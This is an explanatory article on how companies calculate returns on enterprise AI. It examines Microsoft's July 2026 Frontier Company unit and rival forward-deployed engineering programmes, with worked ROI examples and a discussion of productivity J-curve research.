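# Enterprise AI return on investment and the case for Microsoft Frontier Company

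## The July 2026 launch and how a return on AI is calculated

Enterprise AI is the use of artificial intelligence inside companies and public bodies. It includes assistants that draft emails and summarise documents, and agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out a task over many steps. The standard measure of whether spending on enterprise AI pays off is return on investment (ROI), which is the benefit minus the cost, divided by the cost, over a stated period. Businesses across the economy have bought AI tools, but GeekWire reported in July 2026 that many have found that impressive demonstrations do not automatically turn into results. An AI system has to fit a company's own data, rules and established ways of working.

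AI suppliers have begun sending their own staff to help customers get a return on AI. On 2 July 2026 Microsoft announced Microsoft Frontier Company, a $2.5 billion unit whose 6,000 people will work inside customers' organisations to build AI systems and make those systems profitable.

### What Microsoft announced

Judson Althoff, chief executive of Microsoft's commercial business, introduced the unit in a blog post. The unit's "industry and engineering experts" are to design AI systems with customers, deploy them and keep improving them, with measurable business results as the test of success. Althoff argues that AI pays when people who know the industry build it into the way a company works. The unit's president is Rodrigo Kede Lima, previously president of Microsoft Asia, who has spent six years in sales leadership at Microsoft.

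Althoff named four early customers: the London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG), the American farm cooperative Land O'Lakes, the consumer-goods company Unilever and the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk. He described only LSEG's project. Microsoft's staff helped build AI into LSEG Workspace, a product for finance professionals, so that users can ask complex questions and get quick answers from financial data and documents. Althoff wrote that the approach was already producing measurable outcomes at all four, but gave no figures.

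Microsoft will also work through large consulting firms, including Accenture, Capgemini, EY, KPMG and PwC, to reach more customers than 6,000 people can serve. GeekWire noted that Microsoft already had a dedicated practice with Accenture and a five-year, $1 billion alliance with EY before it launched the unit.

Microsoft's web page for the unit carries endorsements from BMW, Northern Trust and Siemens, among others, and the slogan "No pilots. Scale from day one." A pilot is a small trial of a system before a decision on wider use, and it is the cheapest way for a customer to find out that the system will not earn back its cost. Skipping pilots is appealing because many AI projects stall at that stage.

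### What kind of unit it is

Microsoft Frontier Company is a unit of Microsoft, not a legally separate company. A Microsoft spokesperson told GeekWire that the unit has its own leadership and answers for its own finances, but did not describe it as legally separate. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft Launches Its Own Forward Deployed Engineering Unit, the ‘Frontier Company’*, wrote that it is neither a spin-off nor a separate company. MarketScale incorrectly reported that Microsoft had "incorporated a new operating subsidiary", which does not match Microsoft's account.

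The spokesperson told GeekWire that the 6,000 came "primarily from Microsoft's existing engineering and forward-deployed teams", and that the unit would grow through internal moves and outside hiring. Foley's sources described a makeover of older groups, including the former Microsoft Consulting Services and the Cloud Solution Architects programme. GeekWire similarly judged the unit to be more a new push behind work Microsoft was already doing than a new company.

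Not all of the 6,000 people are engineers. The headlines of Tolomia's *Microsoft is deploying 6,000 engineers for customers to accelerate AI adoption* (2026) and The Next Web's *Microsoft launches a $2.5 billion AI deployment business with 6,000 engineers* (2026) suggest that they are, although both articles also mention industry specialists. Foley wrote of "engineers and salespeople". In an interview for Bloomberg Technology's *Microsoft Shifts Strategy on Enterprise AI* (2026), Althoff mentioned colleagues with 20 years in banking or retail and plans to hire many more AI engineers. It is not clear how many of the 6,000 write software and how many advise or sell.

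The budget is even less clear, because Microsoft would not tell GeekWire whether the $2.5 billion is new spending or money from existing budgets, or how long it will take to spend it. Over one year, $2.5 billion is about $417,000 for each of the 6,000 people. Over five years, it is about $83,000 per person per year, less than the salary of a typical American software engineer. According to Tolomia, Microsoft's enterprise and partner services business took in roughly $2.1 billion in the March quarter alone, so the announced sum does not necessarily mean a large expansion.

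### Forward-deployed engineering and the rival programmes

In forward-deployed engineering (FDE), a supplier's technical staff work inside a customer's organisation to build and run systems there. A conventional software supplier sells the tool and leaves the customer to put it to use. Palantir, a data-analysis company that has long supplied the US government, pioneered FDE about two decades ago.

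In a typical OpenAI engagement, engineers first diagnose where AI could create the most value (OpenAI, 2026). They then work with the customer's managers and operating teams to choose a few workflows to start with. The engineers design, build and test a system for these workflows, connecting the AI model to the customer's data, tools and internal controls so that staff can rely on it in daily work. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) describes a hypothetical group of medical practices whose clinicians spend hours each day on documentation, medical coding and insurers' authorisations. The engineers would work with clinicians and IT staff to build tools that fit the way they already work.

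How new this is remains open to dispute. The Stack called FDE a "wildly successful rebrand" of professional services, the trade's older name for paid technical help. *Microsoft's next big bet isn't on a model* (Estrada and Herrera, 2026) reports a friendlier comparison from Shan Sinha, a technology executive who once worked at Microsoft. He compared it with the late 1990s, when businesses paid outside specialists to set up their first websites. Both comparisons point to the same need, because most banks and manufacturers do not employ enough people who can turn a new technology into a working system. Althoff maintains that Microsoft's unit goes "beyond" FDE because it adds industry knowledge and change management, which means getting staff to adopt new ways of working.

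Three rivals launched similar programmes in the two months before Microsoft did. On 30 June, Amazon committed $1 billion to a new organisation inside its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Quartz (2026) reported that engagements would run in cycles of roughly 45 days, with five or six engineers at each client. On 11 May, OpenAI set up the OpenAI Deployment Company, a standalone business that it controls and majority-owns. Its partners are 19 investment and consulting firms led by the private-equity firm TPG, and the initial investment is more than $4 billion. The Next Web gave a figure of $10 billion, which does not appear in OpenAI's statement. The business began with about 150 engineers and specialists from Tomoro, a consultancy that OpenAI agreed to buy, and a second acquisition brings the number of engineers into the hundreds, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire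 Northslope* (2026). On 4 May, Anthropic and the investment firms Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs announced a new company with its own engineering team to serve mid-sized companies. Jon Gray, president of Blackstone, wants it to work both for businesses in Blackstone's portfolio and for others. Anthropic gave no sum, but Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, put the committed capital at about $1.5 billion. The company is now called Ode, according to Dina's *Anthropic and Blackstone launch Ode, an AI implementation firm* (2026).

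### ROI, payback period and realised saving

The formula for ROI is short:

ROI = (benefit − cost) ÷ cost

A project that costs $100,000 and brings in $150,000 within a year has a first-year ROI of 50%. If it brings in only $60,000, the ROI is −40%. ROI has to be given for a specific period, because companies usually pay to set up a system at the start, while the benefits arrive month by month. The same project can show a loss over one year and a profit over three. A related measure, the payback period, is the time it takes for the accumulated benefit to equal what the company has spent.

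Cost is the easier half of the formula to calculate. It includes the charge for the AI itself and the work of connecting it to company data, checking its security, and training staff. Some of these costs never appear on an invoice, such as the hours employees spend learning the tool.

Benefit is much harder to establish. Sometimes a company can observe it directly, for instance when an AI system recovers payments that staff used to miss. More often, the first noticeable effect is that work takes less time, which produces a financial return only if the company uses that time to earn more or spend less. A support team that answers questions faster can serve more customers without hiring, and an accounts department can stop paying for overtime or leave a vacancy open. But a few minutes saved between meetings may go into longer breaks, more email or more careful work. More careful work has some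 value, but a finance department can seldom quantify it.

The ROI formula should include only the realised saving, which is the part of the freed time that becomes more output, more revenue or lower cost. In an endorsement on Microsoft's page for the unit, an executive at the healthcare company McKesson says nurses expect an AI agent to cut some insurance paperwork "from hours to minutes". This is an estimate of time saved, and the return depends on how the nurses and their employer use that time.

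### Two ways of paying for AI

Companies buy AI in two main ways, and the choice affects the cost side of the formula.

With a per-user licence, the customer pays a fixed monthly fee for each employee, regardless of use. The bill is easy to predict because it depends only on the number of licences. The risk is paying for idle licences, since an employee who never opens the assistant costs as much as one who uses it all day.

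Usage-based pricing charges customers according to how much AI computation they consume. Suppliers usually measure this in tokens, the small units of text that AI models read and write. An employee who doesn't use the AI adds nothing to the bill, but heavy use has no natural ceiling. Agents can be especially expensive because one request can set off dozens of steps, each of which consumes tokens. In the Bloomberg interview, Althoff said customers need to avoid a "cost explosion", partly by choosing a cheaper model where it does the job well enough. The launch post also recommends FinOps (financial operations), the practice of tracking and controlling technology spending that varies with use. FinOps can give a company a reliable figure for cost, but it does not by itself show how much of the saved time the company has realised.

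Suppliers have not settled on how to price the engineers' work. AWS will charge fixed prices based on outcomes rather than bill by the hour, according to Constellation Research's *AWS launches forward deployed engineering unit with $1 billion investment* (2026). Amazon's $1 billion will cover cash and credits as well as engineers. The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results* describes AI developers and private-equity firms still working out how to charge clients.

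Lane Shelton of Directions on Microsoft, a firm that advises Microsoft's customers, expects Microsoft to profit from usage charges. Shelton told Foley that free deployment is the cost of winning the customer, "and the consumption meters are the payback", as in Microsoft's earlier campaign to move customers onto its Azure cloud. This is an analyst's interpretation, not a published price list. If it is right, Microsoft can profit from a project through higher usage whether or not the customer does.

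### A worked example

The following example is invented, and its numbers are round ones chosen to show how the calculation works.

A company buys an AI assistant for 1,000 office staff. Licences cost $30 per person per month, or $360,000 a year, and implementation costs $400,000, so the company spends $760,000 in the first year. Each employee saves 20 minutes a day over 220 working days, or about 73 hours a year. At $50 an hour, the time saved across the company is nominally worth $3.67 million.

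If the company counted that whole figure as its benefit, it would report a first-year ROI of about 382%. The ROI is lower if the company counts only the share it realises. The payback periods in the table are calculated on the assumption that the company pays for implementation at the start and for licences monthly, and that the benefit arrives evenly from the first day.

| Share of saved time realised | Benefit in the first year | First-year ROI | Payback period |
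|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $367,000 | about −52% | 60 years |
| 21% | $760,000 | about 0% (break-even) | about 12 months |
| 25% | $917,000 | about +21% | just under 9 months |
| 100% | $3.67 million | about +382% | about 6 weeks |

The employees save the same 20 minutes a day in every row. The company can lose half its money or gain a fifth, depending on what happens to those minutes, so time saved is not yet a return. The break-even share is the cost divided by the nominal value of the time, or $760,000 ÷ $3.67 million, which is just under 21%.

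At 10%, the company gains about $367,000 a year and pays $360,000 of it in licence fees. That leaves less than $7,000 a year to recover the $400,000 it spent on implementation, so the payback period is 60 years.

Small changes in the assumptions can greatly change the break-even point. If only half the staff use the assistant, the time saved halves while the licence bill stays the same, and the company has to realise about 41% of the saving to break even. Under usage-based pricing, the company would not pay for staff who don't use the assistant. But if heavy use of agents brought the average charge to $60 per person per month, first-year costs would rise to $1.12 million and the break-even share to about 31%. Four hours of training for each employee, at the same $50 an hour, would add $200,000 to the original cost and raise the break-even share to about 26%.

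If the supplier absorbed the $400,000 implementation cost, as Shelton expects Microsoft to do, the company would break even after realising only about 10% of the time saved. The project in the first row of the table, which loses half its money, would then roughly cover its costs without any employee working faster.

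## Judson Althoff's three reasons for sending engineers to customers

Putting engineers inside a customer's organisation is expensive, whoever pays. Judson Althoff has given three reasons for doing it: engineers can tie AI projects to measurable business results, they can help customers spend less on AI, and what they learn can improve Microsoft's own products. This list combines points he made in a May 2026 interview with CRN (a trade magazine for companies that resell and install technology), a blog post of 16 June, and the launch post and interviews of 2 July.

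All three reasons fall within Althoff's job. In *Accelerating our commercial growth*, a memo to staff, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2025), wrote that the company had to run its existing business while "building the new frontier". Althoff heads the commercial side of that effort and is responsible for product strategy, services and revenue growth. He can pass a customer's complaint to the people who build the product, but he also has to sell that product, so his arguments need checking against customers' experience.

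### Measurable business outcomes

In *Achieving success with AI*, Microsoft's June post, Althoff wrote that customers keep raising three concerns. They want to know whether AI will strengthen what makes their company distinctive or learn it for the supplier's benefit. They ask whether they can trust AI to deliver a "durable return on investment" within their own security rules. They also want to control its cost.

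To address the question about returns, the engineers start from a result the customer wants. Microsoft's page for the unit describes four stages: identify, build, scale, and operate and optimise. The engineers and the customer choose a business outcome, rethink how staff do the work, and add AI. They then measure the effect with key performance indicators (KPIs), the figures managers use to judge a department, and keep improving.

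A retailer, for example, might be losing sales because its shelves are often empty. The engineers and the retailer's managers would first record how often products run out. They would then trace how an order moves from the shop to the warehouse and remove the steps that cause delay. They would wait until then to build an agent to spot likely shortages and draft new orders. If products run out less often, the retailer can estimate the extra sales and compare them with the cost. If not, the engineers change the agent or the process and measure again.

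Althoff emphasizes redesigning work. In CRN's *Microsoft Commercial CEO Judson Althoff’s AI Mantra*, he recommended applying Lean, a management method for cutting waste, to office work. He said companies should "do the hard yards of process redefinition and then apply AI". He also doubted that anyone could successfully bring AI to a retailer without understanding retail.

Many customers seem to need this kind of help. Althoff told CNBC on launch day that they struggle to choose between models and to decide how AI should fit their existing processes, Tolomia reported. This is hard to reconcile with his statement in Microsoft's launch post the same day that customers have "moved well beyond experimentation". In May, he had told CRN that adoption varied widely between customers, largely because of differences in skills.

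The argument holds only if the improvement comes from the AI and the engineers, which is hard to establish when the process is redesigned at the same time. If the retailer cuts its ordering process from six steps to three and adds an agent in the same month, the shelves may be fuller only because the process is shorter. The retailer could have shortened the process without buying any AI. To separate the two effects, it would need figures from before the project and, ideally, some shops that adopted the new process without the agent. The improvement also has to last after the engineers leave and be worth more than they cost.

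Althoff's case would be weaker if customers with embedded engineers did no better than similar companies that installed the same tools on their own. It would also be weaker if KPIs improved while revenue and costs stayed the same, or if redesign alone produced as large a gain as redesign with AI. Neither of his two posts contains a comparison that could test any of these possibilities.

Althoff has reportedly said that AI could save 20 to 30% of operating costs in functions such as finance and engineering. The figure appears in a profile on the website that hosts the transcript of his Bloomberg Technology interview, without a named customer, a period or a method. It is about efficiency, but Althoff told CRN that he wants AI to bring growth. Growth is harder to credit to AI than a cost cut because sales also depend on prices, competitors and the economy.

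The unit's "No pilots" slogan makes measurement harder still, because a pilot can let a company compare staff who have the AI system with staff who don't. The sensible reading of the slogan is that engineers should work with real data and security rules from the start, so that nobody has to rebuild a successful trial before wider use. A company can do this and still keep a comparison group, for example by switching the system on in some branches a few months before the others.

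### Cost-effective guidance

Althoff's June post describes three levers for controlling the cost of AI: a choice of models, prepared company data, and FinOps.

Model routing saves money by sending each task to the cheapest model that does it well enough. The most advanced models, called frontier models, are expensive, and many tasks don't need them. Althoff gave CRN the example of a supply-chain system in which one agent looks for out-of-stock products. If that agent runs on a frontier model, an engineer may be able to fine-tune a cheaper open-source model, which means training it further for the customer's task, and use that instead.

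An invented example shows when routing saves money. A company's agents handle 1 million requests a month on a frontier model at 5 cents each, for a total of $50,000. Engineers move the 800,000 routine requests to a smaller model that costs half a cent per request, and the bill falls to $14,000. But if the smaller model makes mistakes on 5% of those requests that the frontier model would have handled correctly, and each mistake takes $1 of staff time to fix, the 40,000 mistakes add $40,000. The total is then $54,000, more than the original bill. Routing saves money here only if the extra error rate stays below 4.5%.

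An engineer therefore needs to test models on the customer's own work before switching, because public benchmarks can't show how often a model will misread a particular retailer's stock records. The tests require sample tasks and people who can recognise a good answer, which is one reason to send industry specialists along with software engineers.

Althoff calls the data lever "Your IQ". An agent given raw data uses tokens to work out what the data means. To find out which orders are late, it might search several databases, guess which column holds the promised delivery date, and check whether the company counts weekends. Microsoft IQ is a set of tools for preparing this context in advance. One part, Work IQ, covers how employees work, with whom and on what material. Fabric IQ covers the meaning of business data, and Foundry IQ holds knowledge bases a company builds for its agents.

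Althoff wrote that prepared data brings faster work, higher accuracy and lower token use. He called the result "measurable" but gave no measurements. Someone also has to write the definitions and update them when the business changes. That work is most likely to be worthwhile for data that agents consult thousands of times a day, and may never be worthwhile for a database they rarely open.

For FinOps, Microsoft sells Agent 365, which lets IT staff monitor and manage agents, including those from other suppliers. In June, Althoff wrote that Microsoft was extending it to cover spending. InfoQ's *Recap of Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) lists wider cost controls among the announcements at the company's November conference.

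Microsoft's own IT department shows why a company might want such a tool. When Althoff had his staff turn on Agent 365 in November 2025, they found 500,000 agents producing 65,000 responses a day, according to the CRN interview. That averages one response per agent about every eight days, so many agents must have been nearly or completely idle. The number of agents a company has is therefore a poor guide to how much it uses them, let alone what it gains from them.

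Microsoft's pricing makes these controls more important. Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office work, and GitHub Copilot, its assistant for programmers, both combine a per-user licence with charges for extra use. Copilot Cowork, which went on general sale worldwide on the day of the June post, requires a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence and charges separately for usage. A customer can therefore pay for idle licences and face an open-ended usage bill at the same time.

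Whether the guidance is good value for the customer depends partly on whether it is impartial. Microsoft earns more when customers use more of its services, but the cheapest solution may be a rival's cloud, ordinary software or no AI at all. Althoff told CRN that he expects shortages of computing capacity, which would somewhat reduce Microsoft's incentive to encourage unnecessary use, because it could sell the capacity one customer saves to another.

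The engineers' guidance is cost-effective only if it lowers the full cost of a finished piece of work. That cost includes the engineers' time and the correction of errors, so it may not fall even if the price per token does. It would also count against Althoff's argument if Microsoft's engineers almost never recommended a cheaper product from another supplier.

### Feeding lessons back into Microsoft's products

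Althoff has said less about what Microsoft gets from the engineers' work. When a Bloomberg Technology interviewer asked him whether the unit was a sales strategy or a way to build a Microsoft product, he talked mostly about what customers would keep. He added that Microsoft would also change its platform where necessary to "make our assets better to serve the customer". He called this "the unique linkage of the forward deployed engineering into the Microsoft engineering teams".

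Suppose a Microsoft engineer working at a bank discovers that the company's tools cannot read a common type of payment message. The engineer writes a connector for that bank and reports the gap to the product team. If Microsoft adds a connector to the product, its engineers won't have to write one for the next bank. Over many projects, each deployment should need fewer people and less time. Without this feedback, Microsoft would have to hire more engineers for each new group of customers, as a consulting firm does.

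Palantir is the main precedent. In *Reflections on Palantir*, the blogger nabeelqu describes how the company built tools for recurring jobs such as importing data, making charts and building simple web applications. Palantir eventually gave customers access to the tools, and the resulting product, Foundry, now brings in more than half of the company's revenue. (Microsoft's AI development platform is also called Foundry but is a different product.) Palantir's case shows that a company can turn services into a product, although nabeelqu calls this rare.

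Microsoft can reuse a solution only if many customers have similar enough problems. The engineers also have to learn things Microsoft could not find out more cheaply. Microsoft already gets plenty of feedback by other means. Althoff told CRN that customers had pushed for a choice of models and that Microsoft had built this into its products. Both happened before the new unit existed. In KSL's *Microsoft launches firm to help companies adopt AI*, a Reuters story, he said that Microsoft had "made a mistake" when it tied Copilot to OpenAI's models alone. Microsoft learned this when other developers' models began to catch up.

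The clearest sign of failure would be a deployment time that never falls. If the hundredth bank needs as many engineers for as many months as the fifth, then lessons from customer work are not reaching the product, or are not useful there. New features are weaker evidence of whether those lessons improve the product. InfoQ reported that Microsoft announced a "continuous improvement loop" for Foundry in November 2026, which resembles what Althoff had described in July but does not establish that the engineers' work with customers led to it.

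### Nadella's essay and the promise on customer data

Some customers will not want a supplier to learn from them. Patrick Moorhead, who runs the analyst firm Moor Insights & Strategy, told Reuters that large businesses suspect OpenAI and Anthropic will eventually gain enough expertise through their models to compete with them, especially in coding and law.

Nadella had addressed this fear less than three weeks before the launch. His essay "A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable", posted on 14 June, drew more than 28 million views on X, according to IBTimes UK's *Satya Nadella Warns Against AI Future*. *Microsoft's Satya Nadella*, on the blog climateerinvest (2026), reproduces most of the text.

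Nadella argues that every company needs both human capital (the knowledge, judgement and relationships of its people) and token capital (the AI capability it builds and owns). He wants companies to connect the two in a "learning loop", in which employees use AI in their work and the company records what went well and uses those records to improve the AI.

The essay describes three components of this loop. Private evaluations test whether a model is getting better at the results the business cares about. Private reinforcement learning environments let a model improve by trial and error, using records of the company's real work. A knowledge base makes what the company has learned searchable. Nadella argues that a company that owns all three can replace a general-purpose model and keep its "company veteran" expertise. He treats the ability to switch as the test of whether a company is in control.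 He fears that without this control, a few AI systems will absorb the knowledge of whole industries, and he compares the danger to the damage that outsourcing did to industrial regions.

The argument suits Microsoft. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns of a small number of AI systems* points out that Microsoft's own models lag behind the competition, while the company tries to keep businesses tied to its cloud and tools. Nadella's essay is also in tension with Althoff's post two days later, in which he wrote that models are "commoditizing". If models are becoming cheap and interchangeable, their makers will struggle to capture most of the value. The Decoder notes that Nadella had called models commodities in March 2025 and sounded less sure by the time of the essay. He repeated the warning after the launch, telling enterprises that they were paying for AI twice, as Nolan (2026)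 reported in *Big Tech’s top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much*.

Althoff addressed the essay's concern in the launch post by promising that Microsoft would not use customers' data, intellectual property or competitive advantage to train models "in ways that commoditize what differentiates them in their industry". In the Bloomberg interview, he said that at the end of the engagement, the customer owns any intellectual property the engineers create, along with the data, context and evaluation work.

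The promise in the launch post covers only model training that would make a customer's distinctive strengths widely available. Althoff did not explain who decides when training has that effect, and he did not rule out other uses of what the engineers learn, such as new product features or ready-made industry templates. Some news reports made the promise sound broader. Tolomia wrote that customers would keep full control of their data and knowledge, and Reuters, in a story on KSL, reported that customers would keep the results "rather than send it back to Microsoft".

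The statement about ownership fills part of the gap. A customer that owns the work can keep using it after the engineers leave, and Microsoft should not hand it to a competitor. But owning a finished system may not stop the engineers from applying a similar idea elsewhere. That depends on the contract, which may be stricter than a blog post or television interview. MarketScale's *Microsoft Frontier Co. launches with $2.5 billion and 6,000 engineers* advises customers to involve their legal and data-governance teams early.

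In easy cases, Microsoft can act on product feedback and still keep its data promise. If engineers at a bank report that a payment connector is missing, Microsoft can add one without revealing anything that gives the bank an edge. But if the engineers learn the bank's private rules for deciding which suspicious payments to release, Microsoft should not use them outside the bank.

The difficult cases lie in between. Suppose the engineers discover that fraud investigators work much faster when the agent shows them three similar past cases. Microsoft could build this into a template for all banks without training a model or copying any records. The first bank would still lose some of its lead, and the launch post doesn't rule out such a template.

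Microsoft's emphasis on industry expertise makes such cases more likely. A bank hires these engineers partly because they know how other banks work, and it can hardly expect them to forget what they learn from it when they move to the next bank. A customer could ask for a written rule on what engineers may report to product teams, the right to review those reports, and a waiting period before the same people work for a direct competitor. If Microsoft refused all of these, its promise would offer customers little protection outside model training.

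### Can customers leave?

Microsoft also promises a free choice of models. Althoff says its platform supports more than 11,000, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and open-source developers. He wrote in the launch post that customers should not be locked into a single model or technology vendor.

GeekWire questioned whether this will work in practice. Customers may be able to switch models, but a system built with Microsoft's engineers will naturally run on Microsoft's cloud and related technologies, which makes leaving very difficult. Lane Shelton, the adviser at Directions on Microsoft, told Foley more bluntly that having an embedded engineer help design a company's AI systems amounts to "Microsoft's roadmap being installed as your architecture", and that customers should understand this before they next renew their contracts.

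Microsoft can reply that its tools are open to other companies' agents and data as well as their models. Althoff told CRN that agents built on Google's or Amazon's cloud can connect to Copilot, and that Fabric IQ works with data held by other suppliers. The claim about models has some independent support. Directions on Microsoft (2026), Shelton's own firm, judged in January that organisations would benefit from having one set of tools in Foundry that works with any model.

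The table compares the parts of a typical system.

| Part of the system | Microsoft's product | How open it is |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Foundry | Customers can choose from more than 11,000 models |
| Stored data | Fabric | Data can stay with suppliers such as Snowflake and Databricks |
| Business context | Microsoft IQ | Different models can use it, but it is a Microsoft product |
| Agents | Copilot Studio and Foundry | Agents from Google's and Amazon's clouds can connect to Copilot |
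| Oversight | Agent 365 | It can monitor other suppliers' agents, but it is a Microsoft product |

Most of this openness lets customers connect outside products to Microsoft's. A customer that wants to leave Microsoft must instead move its business context, tests and agents to another supplier, and owning them helps only if that supplier's tools can read them. The freedom to swap models therefore protects a customer against dependence on OpenAI or Anthropic much better than against dependence on Microsoft.

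Althoff's own account of the market supports this concern. He told CRN that the best model changes almost every month and that companies will not rebuild their finance or supply-chain systems each time. In his view, the business context lasts, and he expects "strong monetization" there and in agent harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools and instructions. He was talking about business software in general, but Microsoft sells both. In November, Hinchcliffe (2026) wrote in *Microsoft Ignite 2026* that Microsoft IQ is meant to turn a company's working knowledge into an asset for its agents, and that heads of IT have to decide who controls it.

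A customer could settle the question by applying Nadella's test to the supplier as well as the model. Before expanding a project, it could ask the engineers to move one working process to another company's cloud and record how long the move takes and what it costs. A move of a few days would strongly support Microsoft's reply, while one of many months would show that GeekWire and Shelton are right.

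Lock-in weakens the customer's bargaining position in later years, though it does not by itself make an AI project unprofitable. In the earlier example, the company with 1,000 office staff needs to realise about 10% of the time saved to cover its annual licence fees. If the supplier raised its price from $30 to $45 per person per month and the company could not leave, it would need to realise about 15%.

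## Why economists expect the returns to come late

Althoff's advice to redesign a process before adding AI matches an old idea in economics that a major new technology pays off only after companies have reorganised around it, and that the reorganisation costs money long before it brings any in. If this is right, a poor return in the first year or two is weak evidence that an AI project has failed. But companies selling AI can also use the idea to excuse almost any disappointing result.

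### The productivity J-curve

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2018), Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argue that the same thing tends to happen with any general-purpose technology, meaning one that spreads through the whole economy, keeps improving and leads to further inventions. They expect AI to be such a technology, as steam power and electricity were.

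A company that adopts AI has to change its procedures, train its staff and put its data in order. This work builds organisational know-how, a valuable asset of the kind economists call intangible capital. But accountants mostly record the work as a running cost, so most of the asset never appears on the balance sheet.

While employees are building the hidden asset, they make fewer goods or serve fewer customers, so the company seems less productive. Later, when the asset starts to raise output, the company seems to have improved more than it has, because nobody counts the asset among its inputs. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs past its starting point, like a letter J.

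The usual measure is total factor productivity, which is output divided by the labour and capital that went into it. In simplified form, the error in its growth from one year to the next is:

error in measured productivity growth = (rise in returns from hidden assets − rise in hidden investment) ÷ output

Early on, hidden investment rises faster than the returns from it, so the statistics understate growth. Later the returns catch up, investment levels off, and the statistics overstate growth. Once investment and returns are both steady, the error disappears.

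In an invented example, a company's staff and equipment cost $100 million a year and normally produce $100 million worth of goods. Over three years, the company moves $20 million worth of staff time from production to redesigning work around AI. From the following year on, each dollar invested adds 30 cents of output a year. The last column shows what happens if the project fails and the investment adds nothing.

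| Year | Hidden investment | Return on earlier investment | Measured output | Measured output if the project fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 million | $0 | $95 million | $95 million |
| 2 | $10 million | $1.5 million | $91.5 million | $90 million |
| 3 | $5 million | $4.5 million | $99.5 million | $95 million |
| 4 | $0 | $6 million | $106 million | $100 million |
| 5 | $0 | $6 million | $106 million | $100 million |

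In year 2 of the successful project, returns rise by $1.5 million and hidden investment rises by $5 million. The error is therefore −$3.5 million divided by the previous year's output of $95 million, or about −3.7%, which accounts for the entire fall in measured productivity that year. The staff are working as well as before, but some of their work goes into improving the organisation, which nobody counts as output.

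By the end of year 5, the company has recovered $18 million of the $20 million it invested, a five-year ROI of −10%. The payback period ends four months into year 6, even though the project has been raising output since year 2.

Nobody can observe hidden investment directly, so Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimate it from share prices. They take any excess of a company's market value over its recorded assets as a sign of intangible capital. In the journal version of their paper (2021), they calculate that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level if the intangibles that go with computer hardware and software are counted. They described the effects of AI itself at the time as "small but growing". The method depends on investors pricing companies correctly, so during a bubble it would count inflated share prices as hidden assets.

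The J-curve also seems to be far from universal. Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective*, applied the method to listed companies in five countries from 2006 to 2020. After allowing for software, research and organisational change, they found that official figures understated annual productivity growth by up to 1.6 percentage points in the United States, and by much less in France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom. They suggest that European and Japanese companies rely on American software and have been reluctant to spend heavily on reorganising. Companies that have not made these hidden investments cannot expect a delayed return from them.

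### Electric factories and early computers

The best-known precedent is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David compared to computing in his 1990 article "The Dynamo and the Computer". By 1900, about two decades after the invention of the light bulb, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical drive in American factories, according to Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*.

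*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) describes how factory owners used the new motors. At first, most used "group drive", in which one motor turned a long shaft that powered a group of machines. This let them keep their existing buildings and equipment, but they still had to position the machines around the shafts. Under "unit drive", each machine had its own motor, so owners could build lighter, single-storey factories, arrange machines in the order of the work, and alter one department without shutting down the rest.

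Owners were slow to switch because replacing factories that still worked was not profitable. For about three decades, productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year. Between 1919 and 1929, it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 major industry groups.

Motors were only one cause of the surge. Power from regional utilities became much cheaper from about 1914. Mass immigration from Europe also ended, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade before. Employers hired more carefully, and workers changed jobs less often. David and Wright attribute the surge to the combination of these changes, so a company can't use this history to predict how many years AI will take to pay off.

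The history of factory electrification suggests checking whether a company has changed its procedures to make use of AI. A company that gives everyone an AI assistant but keeps its old procedures is in much the same position as a factory owner who attached an electric motor to the old drive shafts.

Evidence from early business computing supports this view. Using detailed data on American firms, Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002) found in *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor* that computers, reorganised work and new products were complements, meaning that each was worth more when combined with the others. In an earlier version (1999), they described the reorganisation as broader jobs for front-line workers, more decisions made at lower levels, and more self-managing teams. Good managers may be better at both buying computers and organising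 work, so the pattern does not prove that a company would gain by copying it.

### A test on American manufacturers

The most detailed test of the J-curve inside companies comes from manufacturing. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the US Census Bureau on a mandatory 2021 survey that gave them data on about 28,500 plants. They also compared about 55,000 manufacturing firms in 2012 and 2017 and followed their growth to 2021. The survey, which came before the spread of generative AI, asked about technologies such as machine vision and uses such as quality control and equipment maintenance. Only 22.8% of plants used any AI (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*).

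AI use was associated with lower productivity at first. The researchers compared plants one standard deviation apart in AI use, roughly the gap between an average user and a clearly above-average one. After they controlled for size, industry, equipment and management, the plant that used more AI was 1.33% less productive. When they looked at changes within the same firm between 2012 and 2017, the loss was about 2%.

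A third method estimated a much larger loss, about 44%. It used plant managers' reports of whether a lack of AI expertise was a barrier, and assumed that this barrier affects productivity only through the use of AI. The estimate applies to the roughly 3% of the sample that used AI heavily only because expertise was not an obstacle. McElheran and colleagues do not consider it typical of digitally advanced businesses.

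Part of these losses was real output that the manufacturers lost while they rearranged production. By the same method, plants that took up AI ended up with more half-finished goods, more industrial robots and fewer workers. In the original J-curve model, much of the dip is measurement error, because the company is building an asset that the statistics leave out.

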